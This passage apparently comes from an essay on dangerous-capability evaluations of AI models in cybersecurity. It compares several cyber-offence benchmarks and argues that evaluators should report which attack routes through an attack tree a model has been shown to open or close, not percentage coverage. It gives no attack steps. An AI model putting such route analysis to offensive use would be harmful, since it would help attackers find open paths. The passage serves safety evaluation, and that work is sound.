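| OCCULT, by Kouremetis and colleagues | ATT&CK tactics and techniques | Quiz scores and behaviour in simulations | Substitutes for the methods tested |
| CritBench, by Keppler and colleagues | ATT&CK's industrial grid | Success by type of task | Getting into the network |
| SaferAI's, by Murray and colleagues | ATT&CK tactics | Estimated change in harm | Alternative paths, and tests of persuasion |
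| CyScenarioBench, by Irregular | Attack trees | Performance on tasks, paths and campaigns | Outsiders can't check the trees |

An inability safety case, such as Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is the closest thing to a report of closed routes. But without a list of the routes, nobody can check the Gemini case's claim that every route needs stealth.

Evaluators have understandable reasons for not publishing such a list. The ATT&CK grid doesn't list routes, so a team that organises its tests by technique doesn't get them from it. Many evaluators also want to find out what a model can do, so a single success interests them more than many failures. And as models improve, there are fewer routes that evaluators could accurately call closed.

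Still, an evaluator who has a tree can produce the report with little extra work. In the payment example, the simulated fraud showed that one of the nine routes, {a, b}, was open. The tests closed none of the other eight routes, because none of those routes includes a step that the model failed in a fair test. The report would therefore list "one route open, none closed, eight unresolved", where a coverage matrix would give "60% covered" for the same evidence.
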